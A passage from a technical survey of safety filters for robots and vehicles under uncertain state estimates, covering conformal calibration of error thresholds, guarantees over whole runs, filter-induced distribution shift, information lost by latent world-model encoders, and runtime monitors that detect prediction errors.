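In the pursuit, applying the ordinary certificate to the estimate helped little because the filter intervened too late. In the other two tests, a large fixed margin worked as well as the estimation-aware filter but interfered more. In the beacon test, it overrode the controller in 49% of time steps, compared with 29% for the estimation-aware filter. The estimation-aware filter was very cautious in the pursuit, where the noise was deliberately large. Its unsafe region covered 14 to 37 times the area of the ordinary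 certificate's, and it intervened in at least 91% of runs.

The 2.5% collision rate is higher than the 1.1% risk limit for κ = 3. The theorem limits the risk at each instant, not over a whole pursuit, so the result does not contradict it. The neural network that approximates the values may also have raised the collision rate. In a check against a more exact calculation, the network marked 4% to 9% of the unsafe region as safe.

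The theorem also requires the covariance to match or overstate the real spread of the errors. If real errors are twice as large as the covariance implies, three stated standard deviations are only 1.5 real ones, and the 98.9% falls to about 68%. A Kalman filter computes its covariance from its model and the assumed noise levels, and in a linear system the measurements do not affect it. If the model is wrong, as with Doyle's over-strong actuator, the errors can grow while the covariance stays the same. The pursuit test could not reveal this problem because the simulated noise had exactly the strength the estimator assumed. Vahs and colleagues also leave the mismatch between the computed belief and the correct one to future work.

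### Calibrating a threshold from recorded errors

Engineers can use recorded errors instead of assuming a particular error distribution. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) surveys one such method, called split conformal prediction. Engineers first train the estimator, then test it on separate data for which they know the true state. If they record 99 errors, the next error will exceed the 95th smallest with a probability of at most 5%.

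This works because the next error brings the list to 100 and, if the order in which the errors arrived carries no information, is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th. It therefore has a 95% probability of being among the 95 smallest, which puts it within the threshold. The argument holds for any error distribution and any estimator, though a poor estimator will have a large threshold.

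With K recorded errors and an acceptable failure probability δ, the threshold is the error whose rank, counting from the smallest, is (K + 1)(1 − δ) rounded up. If that rank is higher than K, the data cannot support any finite threshold. A failure probability of 5% therefore requires at least 19 recorded errors, and 1% requires at least 99.

The 95% is an average over both which 99 errors the engineers happened to record and what the next error turns out to be. But engineers usually calibrate once and keep using the same threshold. If the recorded errors happened to be small, the threshold will remain too low for all later readings. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes the same distinction between average coverage and coverage for a particular data set, where coverage is the proportion of future errors that fall within the threshold.

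Lindemann and colleagues give the distribution of this coverage across calibration sets, which is a beta distribution when the errors are continuous. With 99 errors at the 5% level, the mean is 95% and the standard deviation is about 2 percentage points. About 45% of calibration sets give coverage below 95%, and one in 40 gives coverage below 90%. With 999 errors, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points.

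Engineers who want assurance about their own threshold can choose a higher rank. Taking the 98th smallest of the 99 errors gives coverage of at least 95% in about 96% of calibration sets. A simpler formula, based on Hoeffding's inequality, requires more than 600 errors for similar assurance.

Lee, Han and Chung (2026), in *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*, compared the two kinds of threshold in simulation. The uncertain quantity was the acceleration of the car in front, and each trial had 10,000 recorded values for calibration. A trial succeeded if at least 80% of its ten-step windows that began safely stayed safe, and the target was for 85% of trials to succeed. The success rate was 52% with the average-case threshold and 99.97% with the Hoeffding correction. The average-case filter allowed for braking of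 1.56 m/s² by the car in front and the corrected filter for 2.10 m/s², while a worst-case filter would have allowed for 8 m/s².

Unlucky calibration probably explains little of the 52%, because 10,000 samples determine the threshold quite precisely. A trial of 1,000 steps has only about 22 misses, give or take five, so even a perfect average-case threshold would fall short in about half of the trials. The correction helped mainly by reducing the expected misses from 2.2% of steps to about 0.8%.

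### From one step to a whole run

A filter that checks the distance ten times a second makes 100 checks in ten seconds. If the error at each check has a 99% probability of being within the threshold, and the errors are independent, the probability that all 100 are within it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Other patterns of error give different results. If the only cause of misses is a fault that lasts the whole run, such as a badly mounted radar, 1% of runs consist entirely of misses and the other 99% have none. At the opposite extreme, every run could have exactly one miss, at a random step. Each step would still have a 99% probability of being within the threshold, but no run would be free of misses, so the per-step probability alone doesn't guarantee any chance of completing 100 steps without a miss.

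Engineers can get a guarantee that holds however the steps depend on one another by dividing the acceptable risk among them. For a 99% guarantee over 100 steps, each step may fail with a probability of at most 0.01%. Calibrating to that level takes at least 9,999 recorded errors.

Lee and colleagues assume independence instead. To limit the risk to ε over H steps, they allow each step a failure probability of at most

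1 − (1 − ε)^(1/H)

A 20% risk over ten steps corresponds to a 2.2% risk per step. In their simulation, ten steps last a tenth of a second, and the simulation draws a new acceleration for the car in front at each step. A real car that starts braking usually continues for a while, so its acceleration at each step depends on earlier ones. They acknowledge that their guarantee does not directly cover such dependence.

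*Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much persistent errors matter. Its cruise-control filter received the true current state but predicted the next one using a model in which the car in front keeps its speed. In one-step tests, 97% of prediction errors were within the calibrated threshold, but only 47.5% of 100-step runs stayed within it throughout, and none of the 500-step runs did.

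If errors had been independent, about 5% of the 100-step runs would have had no misses. The real figure was higher because the misses clustered, with 97% of them occurring while the car in front was accelerating or braking. That car first braked after eight seconds in one scenario and ten in the other, so about half of the 100-step runs, which last ten seconds, probably ended before any braking began. The one-step tests used random cruising, so the change in driving conditions also explains part of the drop from the 97% measured in those tests. A miss does not always cause a safety violation. The car kept a safe gap in 79% of the 500-step runs, even though the calibrated threshold failed in all of them.

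### A bound on the true state for a whole trajectory

Treating each run as a single data point allows the errors at different steps to depend on each other in any way. Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, record only the largest estimation error in each calibration run and sort these maxima to find the threshold. If the largest error in the next run is within the threshold, so are all the others.

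To turn this into a guarantee about the true state, Jahanshahi and Chen first allow for growth in the error between sampling times, which gives an error radius r for every moment. They then replace the safety function with its worst value over all states within that radius:

ℓ(x̂) = the smallest value of h(x̂ + error), over all errors of size r or less

Next they compute a control barrier-value function for the estimator's equations, with an adversary controlling the effects of noise and modelling errors. This function combines the reachability game with a barrier condition that a filter can check online. A filter that enforces the condition keeps ℓ at zero or above for the whole run. Whenever the estimation error stays within the radius, the true state is among those that ℓ covers, so it is safe too. At the 5% level, the true state is therefore safe throughout the run with probability at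 least 95%.

They tested the guarantee on a simulated vehicle that moved among round obstacles and measured only its position. From 500 five-second calibration runs, they obtained a threshold of 0.0742. They report that the vehicle was safe more often than the guarantee required, but give no figure. The theorem does not strictly apply, because they assume that the error grows by at most 0.0146 per second between samples, while the disturbance in their model can change the velocity error by 0.1 per second. Over a sampling interval of 0.02 seconds, this difference is small compared with the threshold.

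The method is expensive in data, because a five-second run with 250 samples counts as one data point, and engineers need the true state throughout every calibration run. They also still have to decide whether an average over calibration sets is good enough. A "95% guarantee" can therefore mean any of four things, each with its own calibration procedure:

| What has a 95% probability | What engineers record | Which value becomes the threshold |
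|---|---|---|
| The next error is within the threshold, averaged over calibration sets | 99 single errors | 95th smallest |
| The next error is within this particular threshold, with 96% confidence | 99 single errors | 98th smallest |
| Every error in the next run is within the threshold, averaged over calibration sets | The largest error in each of 99 runs | 95th smallest |
| Every error in the next run is within this particular threshold, with 96% confidence | The largest error in each of 99 runs | 98th smallest |

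Jahanshahi and Chen's guarantee is of the third kind. Even the fourth kind holds only on average over driving conditions. If 5% of runs take place in fog, the error could exceed the threshold in every foggy run.

### When the filter changes the errors

All four guarantees assume that the calibration data and the new data point are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from the same distribution are exchangeable. A safety filter can violate this assumption by changing how the system behaves.

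Suppose engineers record a camera's distance errors during normal driving, then install a filter that brakes hard near obstacles. Hard braking tips the front of the car down, which might make the camera's estimates worse. If the recordings contain few emergency stops, an error threshold based on them will mostly reflect gentle driving, and the errors may exceed it when the filter intervenes.

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, acknowledge this limitation in their own robot filter, where exchangeability can fail if the calibration data contain no recovery actions. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes the same effect on robots that learn from demonstrations, since a filter that changes their actions also changes the states they reach. Even adjusting an existing filter can cause a shift. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*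 (2025), changing the threshold at which a filter took over did not have the steady effect the researchers expected. They suggest this was because they ran only 50 trials and had collected the training data with a different threshold.

Zhou and colleagues prove that when the distribution changes, average one-step coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If 8% of the new readings come from emergency stops and the rest are as before, coverage of 95% can fall to about 87%. Average coverage can be that high even if every reading during an emergency stop is a miss. Zhou and colleagues assume a limit on the distance and do not estimate it.

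One remedy is to calibrate with the filter switched on, but each threshold then affects how the filter acts, and so affects the runs used to set the next threshold. Jahanshahi and Chen therefore repeat the calibration until the threshold settles. Repeating it had no effect in their example, because control inputs affect the true state and the estimate equally, so the filter could not change the errors.

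Zhou and colleagues also found little effect. They calibrated thresholds on whole runs and then used them to set a new filter's margins. The largest error stayed within the threshold in 165 of 180 runs with the old filter and 164 of 180 with the new one. The largest errors arose when the simulated car in front braked, and that car did not react to the car behind.

A pedestrian may decide not to cross if a car accelerates, so recordings made around a slow car do not represent how pedestrians behave around a fast one. Binny and Dixit (*Who Moved My Distribution?*, 2025) call this an endogenous distribution shift, because the controller's own response to uncertainty causes it.

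Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, propose changing the car's plan in stages. In their example, the car starts with a cautious plan that allows pedestrians to stray 2 m from their predicted path. Engineers record how far pedestrians actually stray under that plan and calibrate a smaller radius. Before they adopt a bolder plan, they add an allowance:

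β × the largest change in the car's control input

where β limits how strongly a pedestrian's path can respond to the car. If the calibrated radius is 1.2 m, β is 0.5 and the acceleration changes by at most 0.4 m/s², the new plan needs a radius of 1.4 m. The guarantee then depends on β, which comes from Lipschitz constants for pedestrian behaviour. These are at least as hard to establish as the constant K in Dean and colleagues' bound for learned perception.

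Other methods, such as adaptive conformal inference, adjust the threshold during operation as errors are observed. Engineers can also reweight the calibration data in advance. If the new controller will encounter a situation twice as often as the old one did, each error recorded in that situation counts twice. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that these frequency ratios are hard to calculate when situations have many dimensions, as camera images do. Reweighting also cannot help with emergency stops if the calibration data contain none.

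## When the estimate leaves out something safety depends on

Margins and probabilities account for errors in quantities that the system estimates. They cannot account for a quantity that the estimate leaves out, such as the braking car's grip on an icy road. An engineer who knows that grip matters can add it to the state. With learned perception, the engineer may not know what is missing, because a neural network determines what the estimate contains.

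Many camera-based robots use an encoder, a learned function that compresses each observation into a shorter list of numbers called the latent state. Another learned function predicts how the latent state changes after each action, and the two together form a latent world model. Engineers can use this model to build safety filters for conditions that are hard to write as a formula, such as not spilling a container's contents. The filter computes its certificate from the latent state, so it gives the same result for any two situations with the same latent state.

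Mathematicians call the set of true states that share a latent state the fiber of that latent state. Suppose an encoder for the car outputs only distance and speed. At 40 m and 20 m/s, the fiber includes a state with a dry road, where h is 15 m, and one with an icy road, where the car needs 100 m to stop and h is −60 m. The filter receives the same latent state in both cases, so it makes the same decision for both.

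Ordinary estimation error also leaves a set of possible states. A better sensor would shrink that set but leave the car's fiber unchanged, because the encoder would still output only distance and speed. In *From Points to Sets*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) pass the whole set of states left by estimation error through the encoder and use the worst certificate value in the result. In their simulation, a quadrotor carrying a hanging load flew through a gate without a collision in all five runs, compared with one of five when the filter used only the estimated state.

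### An exact model that always reports safe

Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, constructed a system for which no latent certificate is possible. It has two state variables, and the encoder keeps only x₁:

z = x₁

rate of change of x₁ = u

rate of change of x₂ = b·x₁ − a·x₂

h = 1 − x₁ − ℓ·x₂

Here z is the latent state, u is the control input, and a, b and ℓ are constants. Because ℓ is positive, a larger x₂ is less safe, and because a is negative, x₂ grows by itself. The latent model only has to predict that z changes at the rate u, and this prediction is exactly right.

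An engineer who knew nothing about x₂ might use 1 − z as the certificate. Suppose a = −1 and ℓ = 0.5, and two runs start at x₁ = 0 with no control input. In one run x₂ starts at 0 and stays there, while in the other it starts at 0.1 and grows exponentially.

| Time (s) | Latent certificate in both runs | True h if x₂ starts at 0 | True h if x₂ starts at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
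| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | −1.7 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | −19 |

Choosing a different certificate does not help, because a function of the latent state can guarantee safety only if it never exceeds the true h at any state the system can reach. In this system, h has no lower bound across the states whose latent state is z = 0, so no finite value at z = 0 is low enough.

A monitor with access only to latent states and actions cannot detect the failure either. Both runs produce the same latent states and actions at every moment, so any alarm computed from that history sounds in both runs or in neither. This includes monitors that compare each prediction with the next observation, because the latent model's predictions are correct in both runs.

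The impossibility depends on three conditions: x₂ never affects the latent state, x₂ grows unless something corrects it, and h falls without limit as x₂ grows. If the rate of change of x₁ included an extra term c·x₂, software could recover x₂ from the movement of z, though the calculation would greatly magnify sensor noise when c is small. If a were positive, x₂ would stay within a limited range, and a margin could cover it.

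The third condition matters because a hidden variable can grow forever yet have only a limited effect on safety. Mootz and colleagues show this by replacing x₂ in the formula for h with tanh(x₂), which never exceeds 1. The function 1 − z − ℓ is then a valid certificate. With ℓ = 0.5, keeping z at or below 0.5 guarantees safety however large x₂ becomes.

The same failure can occur in the cartpole, a standard test system in which a cart moves along a track to balance a pole. Safety here means keeping the cart on a 4 m track. Suppose an encoder keeps the pole's angle and angular speed but discards the cart's position and velocity. Without friction, the pole's motion depends on the force applied to the cart but not on the cart's position or velocity.

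Mootz and colleagues simulated two runs with the pole at the same initial angle. In the first, the cart started at rest in the middle of the track. In the second, it started 1.5 m from the middle, moving outwards at 0.5 m/s. The latent states were identical throughout, but the first cart left one end of the track after 9.0 seconds and the second left the opposite end after 1.8 seconds.

### How training can discard a variable that matters

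Training can unintentionally produce an encoder with the same kind of defect as a cartpole filter that ignores the cart. One common method, the joint-embedding predictive architecture, trains the encoder and the latent model together so that the next latent state is easy to predict. An encoder that always gave the same output would make prediction trivial, so a second training term keeps the latent states spread out.

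*Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) proves that an encoder can score perfectly on both terms while discarding every unstable mode. An unstable mode is a pattern of deviation that grows unless a controller corrects it, like the tilt of a balanced pole. In the proof, the encoder keeps only stable variables that the unstable ones do not influence. Its latent states are then well spread and exactly predictable, as z is in the two-variable system.

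The theorem shows only that this can happen. In a simulated cartpole test, a linear-quadratic regulator designed from the latent model failed to balance the pole in all ten trials. It succeeded in all ten after Toso and colleagues changed the training to require another network to reconstruct each sequence's actions from its first and last latent states. Even with the original training, two planners that repeatedly simulated the future and replanned succeeded in at least nine of ten trials. The original encoder had therefore kept enough information for the planners, although the regulator could not use it.

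Training an encoder for a task does not solve the problem either. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a variable that determines which action is safe.

### A guarantee with two margins

When the hidden variable's effect on safety is limited, a latent certificate can still guarantee something about the true state. An earlier theorem in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the margin for errors in the latent model. Let φ be the certificate, and suppose the controller keeps φ from falling faster than αφ in the latent model. Let γ be the largest difference between the latent state's true and predicted rates of change, and let L be the steepest slope of φ.

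Model error can make φ fall at most Lγ faster than predicted. But if φ drops to −Lγ/α, the barrier condition requires it to rise at rate Lγ in the model, which is enough to cancel the error. So if φ starts above −Lγ/α, it can never fall below that value.

This is still a statement about φ, not h. Lutkus and colleagues connect the two by requiring that no unsafe true state share a latent state with the certified set. In the two-variable system, every latent state corresponds to at least one unsafe true state, so no latent state meets this requirement and their theorem does not apply.

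Mootz and colleagues replace this yes-or-no requirement with a number, the fiber defect. They choose a reference state on each fiber and define D(z) as the largest amount by which h at any other reachable state on that fiber falls below h at the reference. If φ never exceeds h at the reference states, then at every moment

h(x) ≥ φ(z) − D(z) ≥ −(Lγ/α + D̄)

where D̄ is the largest fiber defect that the system can encounter. The right-hand side is zero or negative, so the formula does not guarantee safety as it stands. Engineers have to subtract both margins from the certificate and check that the controller can still satisfy the barrier condition for the stricter version.

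The two-variable system shows how large the second margin can be. In this example, z is held at 0.5, b = 1, ℓ = 0.5, and x₂ can start anywhere between −0.5 and 0.8. This table uses x₂ = 0 as the reference state. In every row, the model error is zero and the latent certificate is 0.5.

| a (how strongly x₂ settles) | Upper limit of x₂ | Fiber defect | Lower limit of true h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
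| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 2.5 | −2.0 |
| 0 or less | none | infinite | none |

The margin for model error can also be too large for a guarantee to hold. Wu and colleagues calculated the worst error of their quadrotor's latent model and found that the guarantee did not carry over to the physical system, so their five collision-free flights are test results without a proof.

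For linear systems, Mootz and colleagues give a test of whether a finite margin is possible. Engineers find the combinations of state variables that never affect the latent state, then exclude those that die out on their own. If h depends on any that remain, no continuous latent certificate exists. Otherwise, every certificate that meets the theorem's conditions carries over with a finite margin.

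The test assumes the variables that affect the latent state stay bounded, and the negative result also requires some conditions on the starting states. The test does not cover borderline cases in which a hidden variable neither grows nor decays by itself, such as the cart's position. It requires only the encoder, the dynamics and the slope of h, so engineers can run it before they train a controller.

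*Functional Observers for Output-Feedback Safety with High-Order Control Barrier Functions* gives a corresponding condition for systems with ordinary sensors. Software can estimate the quantities a safety constraint depends on if and only if the hidden modes that affect the constraint decay. This is less demanding than what Toso and colleagues require to stabilise a whole system, which is that every unstable mode affects the latent state.

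### Sixty cartpole encoders

Mootz and colleagues estimated both margins for encoders, small neural networks that compress the cartpole's four state variables into a latent state of two numbers. They trained 30 plain encoders to make the latent state predictable and to support imitation of an expert controller. They trained another 30 on the same data, but also required that a linear formula could recover the cart's position from the latent state.

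The controller for one plain encoder drove the cart off the track, and the experimenters excluded it. They counted an estimated bound as usable if the certificate's highest value was larger than the two margins combined.

| | Plain encoders | Encoders trained to retain cart position |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in recovering cart position | 13.9 cm | 0.6 cm |
| Latent-model error, average | 0.96 | 1.29 |
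| Latent-model error, range | 0.23–2.27 | 0.38–3.49 |
| Estimated fiber defect, median | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Encoders with a usable bound | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

In this experiment, h is 1 at the middle of the track and 0 at either end, so a defect of 0.8 covers most of the available range. In the plain encoders' worst cases, a cart near the middle and a cart about 1.5 m away had almost the same latent state. The estimated defects of the two groups of encoders did not overlap. Model error did not separate the groups and was slightly higher on average in the encoders with usable bounds.

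The number of retaining encoders with a usable bound depends on a design choice, the rate α at which the certificate is allowed to fall. A lower α makes the model-error margin larger. At α = 4, the value used in the table, 29 of the 30 retaining encoders had a usable bound, but at α = 1 only three did. None of the plain encoders had one at any of the four rates tested.

Mootz and colleagues stress that these estimates do not certify any encoder. The estimates come from sampled states, and the estimated defect may be too high or too low. All 59 controllers kept the cart on the track, so the experiment does not show that the plain ones behaved less safely. In the excluded case, the cart reached the end of the track while the certificate still read 0.26. The encoders also received the true state as input, which a robot with a camera does not have.

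### Melting wax and pouring rice

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, studied missing information on a real robot arm. They distinguish an estimation gap from a prediction gap. In an estimation gap, the observations do not show whether the system is safe now. In a prediction gap, a failure is visible when it happens, but earlier observations do not show that it is coming.

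To create an estimation gap, they had the arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The wax was not supposed to exceed 72°C, and a colour camera gives little indication of temperature. The ordinary controller left the pan where it was, so the safety filter had to lift it in time. A filter whose world model used both colour and infrared images lifted the pan in all 20 trials. A filter that used only colour images failed to lift it in 85% of trials.

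For the prediction gap, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might be empty or full of rice. The colour camera could detect spilled rice but not rice inside the bottle. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model gave a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that then caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake only once.

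Kim and colleagues propose a test for estimation gaps based on mutual information, which measures how much an observation X reduces uncertainty about a label Y. Here Y is either "safe" or "unsafe", and the score is the fraction of the uncertainty that the observation removes:

score = (H(Y) − H(Y|X)) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, which measures its uncertainty before the observation, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A score of 0 means the observation gives no information about safety, and 1 means it fully determines the label. To estimate H(Y|X), they train a simple linear classifier on the encoder's output and measure how much probability it gives to the correct labels. This gives a lower bound on the information, up to sampling error, so a low score might also mean the classifier failed to extract it.

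| Task | Colour camera | Other sensor | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax (other sensor: infrared) | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Rice (other sensor: touch) | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.97 |

Overall accuracy alone would have made the camera look much better on the wax task. The classifier labelled 87% of the colour images correctly, but its average accuracy across the safe and unsafe classes was only 63%, where guessing would give 50%.

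The test does not detect prediction gaps. For example, the camera scores 0.96 on the rice task because spilled rice is easy to see, so the current image almost always shows whether a spill has already happened. Kim and colleagues look for prediction gaps by running the world model 16 steps ahead without new observations and comparing its predicted labels with the real ones. Averaging the results can still hide a gap. The two rice models had almost the same overall score, but when they disagreed, the one with touch was right about three-quarters of the time.

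Missing information can also distort what a filter learns to do. In a simulation that mimics the wax task, a vehicle had to leave a hot area before it overheated, but the colour images showed the damage only after the vehicle had left. A filter given only colour images learned to keep the vehicle in the hot area, where no damage would appear in the images. A filter that also received infrared images drove the vehicle out in time.

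Kim and colleagues partly fixed the wax problem without adding a sensor to the deployed robot. They trained a world model to reconstruct infrared images from colour ones, and the resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials using only the colour camera. Its information score stayed low, at 0.15, and it lifted the pan earlier and at more variable temperatures than the filter with infrared input. The colour-only filter had learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating but still could not measure how hot the wax was.

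For the rice, they kept the world models and used conformal calibration to set the highest predicted spill probability the filter would accept, aiming to allow at most 12% of spill-causing actions. The resulting limit was 2% for the camera-only model and 24% for the model with touch. With a full bottle, both filters allowed a spill in 14% of trials. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the camera-only filter allowed pouring in 18% of trials and the filter with touch allowed it in 60%.

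In the terms of the impossibility theorem, the bottle is a mild case because its hidden contents do not grow and can at worst fill it. A filter can therefore guarantee safety by treating every bottle as full, but it then also blocks pouring from empty ones.

### The cost of caution

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure this conservatism using only recorded actions and labels for whether each action turned out to be safe. Computing the fiber defect requires the true state and a formula for h, which such records lack. Two recorded images also almost never produce exactly the same latent state, so Mootz et al. group similar latent states and actions into cells.

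If a cell contains both safe and unsafe actions, a filter that makes one decision per cell cannot refuse the unsafe ones without refusing the safe ones too. The overlap is the percentage of safe actions in such mixed cells. Suppose 100 safe actions fall into three cells, with 60 in a cell with no unsafe actions, 30 in a cell with five unsafe actions and 10 in a cell with 20 unsafe actions. The overlap is 40%, so any filter of this kind that refuses every recorded unsafe action must also refuse at least 40 of the safe ones.

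They used the overlap to compare three designs in a simulated maze. A planner pushed a ball towards a goal, and a block stood in a different place in each episode. The block was visible in the camera images but did not appear in the readings of the ball's position and speed. An action counted as a hazard if the ball touched a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards.

The simplest design gives the filter the planner's latent state, which comes from a world model trained without safety labels. A second design adds the labels to the world model's training. A third leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate encoder for the filter, using only the safety labels. The researchers calibrated all three filters to accept about 2% of hazards.

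| | Planner's latent state | Labels added to world model | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused by the trained filter | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Hazards caused by the block that the filter accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of reachable goals, but 48% of all its episodes ended in a collision. With the separate safety encoder, about 7% did. The other two filters had fewer collisions still, partly because they stopped the ball short of most goals.

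The planner's latent state contained almost no information about the block's position. The researchers created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in that position, making the same action safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter on the planner's latent state gave the same decision for both scenes in every pair, while the filter with the separate encoder gave the correct decision for both scenes in 86% of pairs. The planner's encoder had been trained with the action-reconstruction method of Toso and colleagues, which preserves information about variables that the actions can influence. Pushing the ball cannot move the block, so this training did not require the encoder to retain the block's position.

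A separate encoder can recover information that the planner's encoder discarded, but not information that is missing from the images. It would not help the camera-only robot find out whether an opaque bottle is full.

Some filters can refuse a smaller share of safe actions than the overlap. The trained filters could refuse only about 30% when the overlap was above 90% because they used the latent state itself instead of cells. The overlap also depends on the size of the cells. Halving the number of groups of latent states raised the separate encoder's overlap to 52–54%, and doubling the number lowered it to 37%.

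A filter can refuse more safe actions even when it receives more information. The same kind of classifier refused 25.9% of safe actions when it received the full true state, more than when it received the separate encoder's output. That encoder's training had presumably made the relevant information easier to use.

The filter on the planner's latent state accepted 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused, but only 1.8% of hazards overall, which is within its 2% limit. The limit applies to the average over all hazards, and most involved walls, which the filter could avoid using the ball's position and speed. These results come from one maze and one world model. The calibration data consisted of random actions, and Mootz and colleagues leave extending the limit to actions that a planner chooses for future work.

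## Checking the estimate against observations during operation

A running system cannot compute its own estimation error, because that would require the true state. It can only compare quantities it has, such as the outputs of several models, a prediction and the reading that follows it, or the readings of two sensors. A mismatch shows that something is wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence that the estimate is right, because the quantities may share the same error. No monitor of the latent state can detect certain errors, such as the one from the hidden x₂ in the two-variable system.

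### Three signals from a latent world model

The latent safety filters in this section use a learned reachability value V(z), the smallest safety margin the robot will have from latent state z onward if it acts as safely as possible. Engineers train V on futures simulated inside the world model, so V inherits the model's errors. Three filters are designed to detect those errors in different ways.

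Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, use disagreement. Their filter, UNISafe, has several networks that each predict a probability distribution for the next latent state from the current one and the action. The score is

disagreement = entropy of the pooled prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

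Subtracting the average removes the noise that each network predicts and leaves the uncertainty that comes from a lack of training data. UNISafe treats any transition where this uncertainty exceeds a calibrated threshold as a failure to avoid. In a simulated task where a robot arm pulled the middle block from a stack of three, the failure rate was 20% with UNISafe, 30% with an ordinary latent filter and 41% with no filter. Unfinished attempts rose from 1% to 8%.

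The calibration limits false alarms on familiar data, but not missed errors. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction can be wrong even when the transition is familiar, and assume that no unknown disturbances occur during operation.

ACoFi, the filter that Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, propose, checks whether the safety score is consistent with its own training target. Before the robot acts, a learned function Q(z, a) gives the expected safety of taking action a. After the next observation, which gives a new latent state z′, the software computes

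R = (1 − γ)·l(z) + γ·min(l(z), V(z′))

where l(z) is the current safety margin and γ is a number just below 1. Training pushes Q towards R. If Q turns out higher than R, the earlier score was too optimistic, and ACoFi becomes quicker to override the robot's ordinary controller.

In a simulated obstacle course, ACoFi at its strictest setting reduced unsafe steps from 140 to 20 per 1,000, while the number of goals reached per run fell from 1.16 to 0.80. A step counted as unsafe if the learned value was too low, whether or not the vehicle hit something. The guarantee is also about the learned value, which in the long run falls below a computed limit in at most a chosen share of steps. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee.

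Cao and Bansal measure prediction error directly. If ẑ is the latent state that the world model predicted and z is the one that the encoder infers from the new observation, the error is

e = ‖z − ẑ‖

### A car that moves 1.5 times too fast

To compare the signals, Cao and Bansal simulated a car that steers around an obstacle using images of the scene. They trained the world model on 1,500 runs at normal speed, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. In the run they describe, the car entered the zone at the tenth time step and hit the obstacle when it used UNISafe, ACoFi or a filter with no adaptation.

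UNISafe's disagreement score stayed below its threshold until the collision. A map of the score across positions and headings showed no noticeable difference between inside and outside the zone. The score depends only on the current latent state and action, not on what happens next. The car's position, heading and steering command were familiar from training, so the networks made similar predictions, all of which were wrong about the speed.

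ACoFi's score uses the next observation only through V. The score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone. Suppose V is 1 wherever the car can still turn away with plenty of room. The model predicts the car will advance 1 m, but it advances 1.5 m, to a position where V is also 1. The prediction error is 0.5 m, but Q and R are both 1, so the consistency score is zero. V is too high at the new position because it is based on the car turning at normal speed, and at 1.5 times that speed the car needs more room.

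In its developers' own tests with changing speeds, ACoFi cut the average number of unsafe steps from 3.8 to 2.0 per run of about 600 steps. The speed in those tests varied at random around the value used in training, so a value function for normal speed was right on average, whereas the error in the slippery zone was always in the same direction.

The prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone, and Cao and Bansal's filter steered it away from the obstacle.

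### From prediction errors to a worst case

Their filter repeats five steps:

1. The encoder infers z from the new observation, and the software adds the error e to a list.
2. The software uses the list to choose a radius q.
3. The world model predicts the next latent state, ẑ′, for the proposed action.
4. An optimiser searches for the lowest value of V among latent states within q of ẑ′.
5. If that value is at or below a threshold, a learned safety policy takes over. Otherwise the proposed action goes ahead.

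For the second step, they use adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed for data whose distribution changes over time. After every step, it changes the share of recorded errors that may exceed the radius:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target share of misses, αₜ is the share used to choose the radius at step t, and λ sets the speed of adjustment. The term errₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise.

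Cao and Bansal use α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, so each miss lowers αₜ by 0.04, which tends to widen the radius, and each step without a miss raises it by 0.01. Five misses in a row from the starting value bring αₜ to zero, and the rule then makes the radius infinite. With a larger λ, the radius would adjust faster but fluctuate more.

An infinite radius would be useless because the search would find latent states that correspond to no physical situation. Cao and Bansal cap the radius using calibration runs. For each calibration run of their simulated arm, they found the error level that the run exceeded in at most 10% of its steps. They then chose a cap high enough to cover this level in about 95% of runs. The radius starts at the cap, so the filter is most cautious when it has little data.

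### What the coverage theorem bounds

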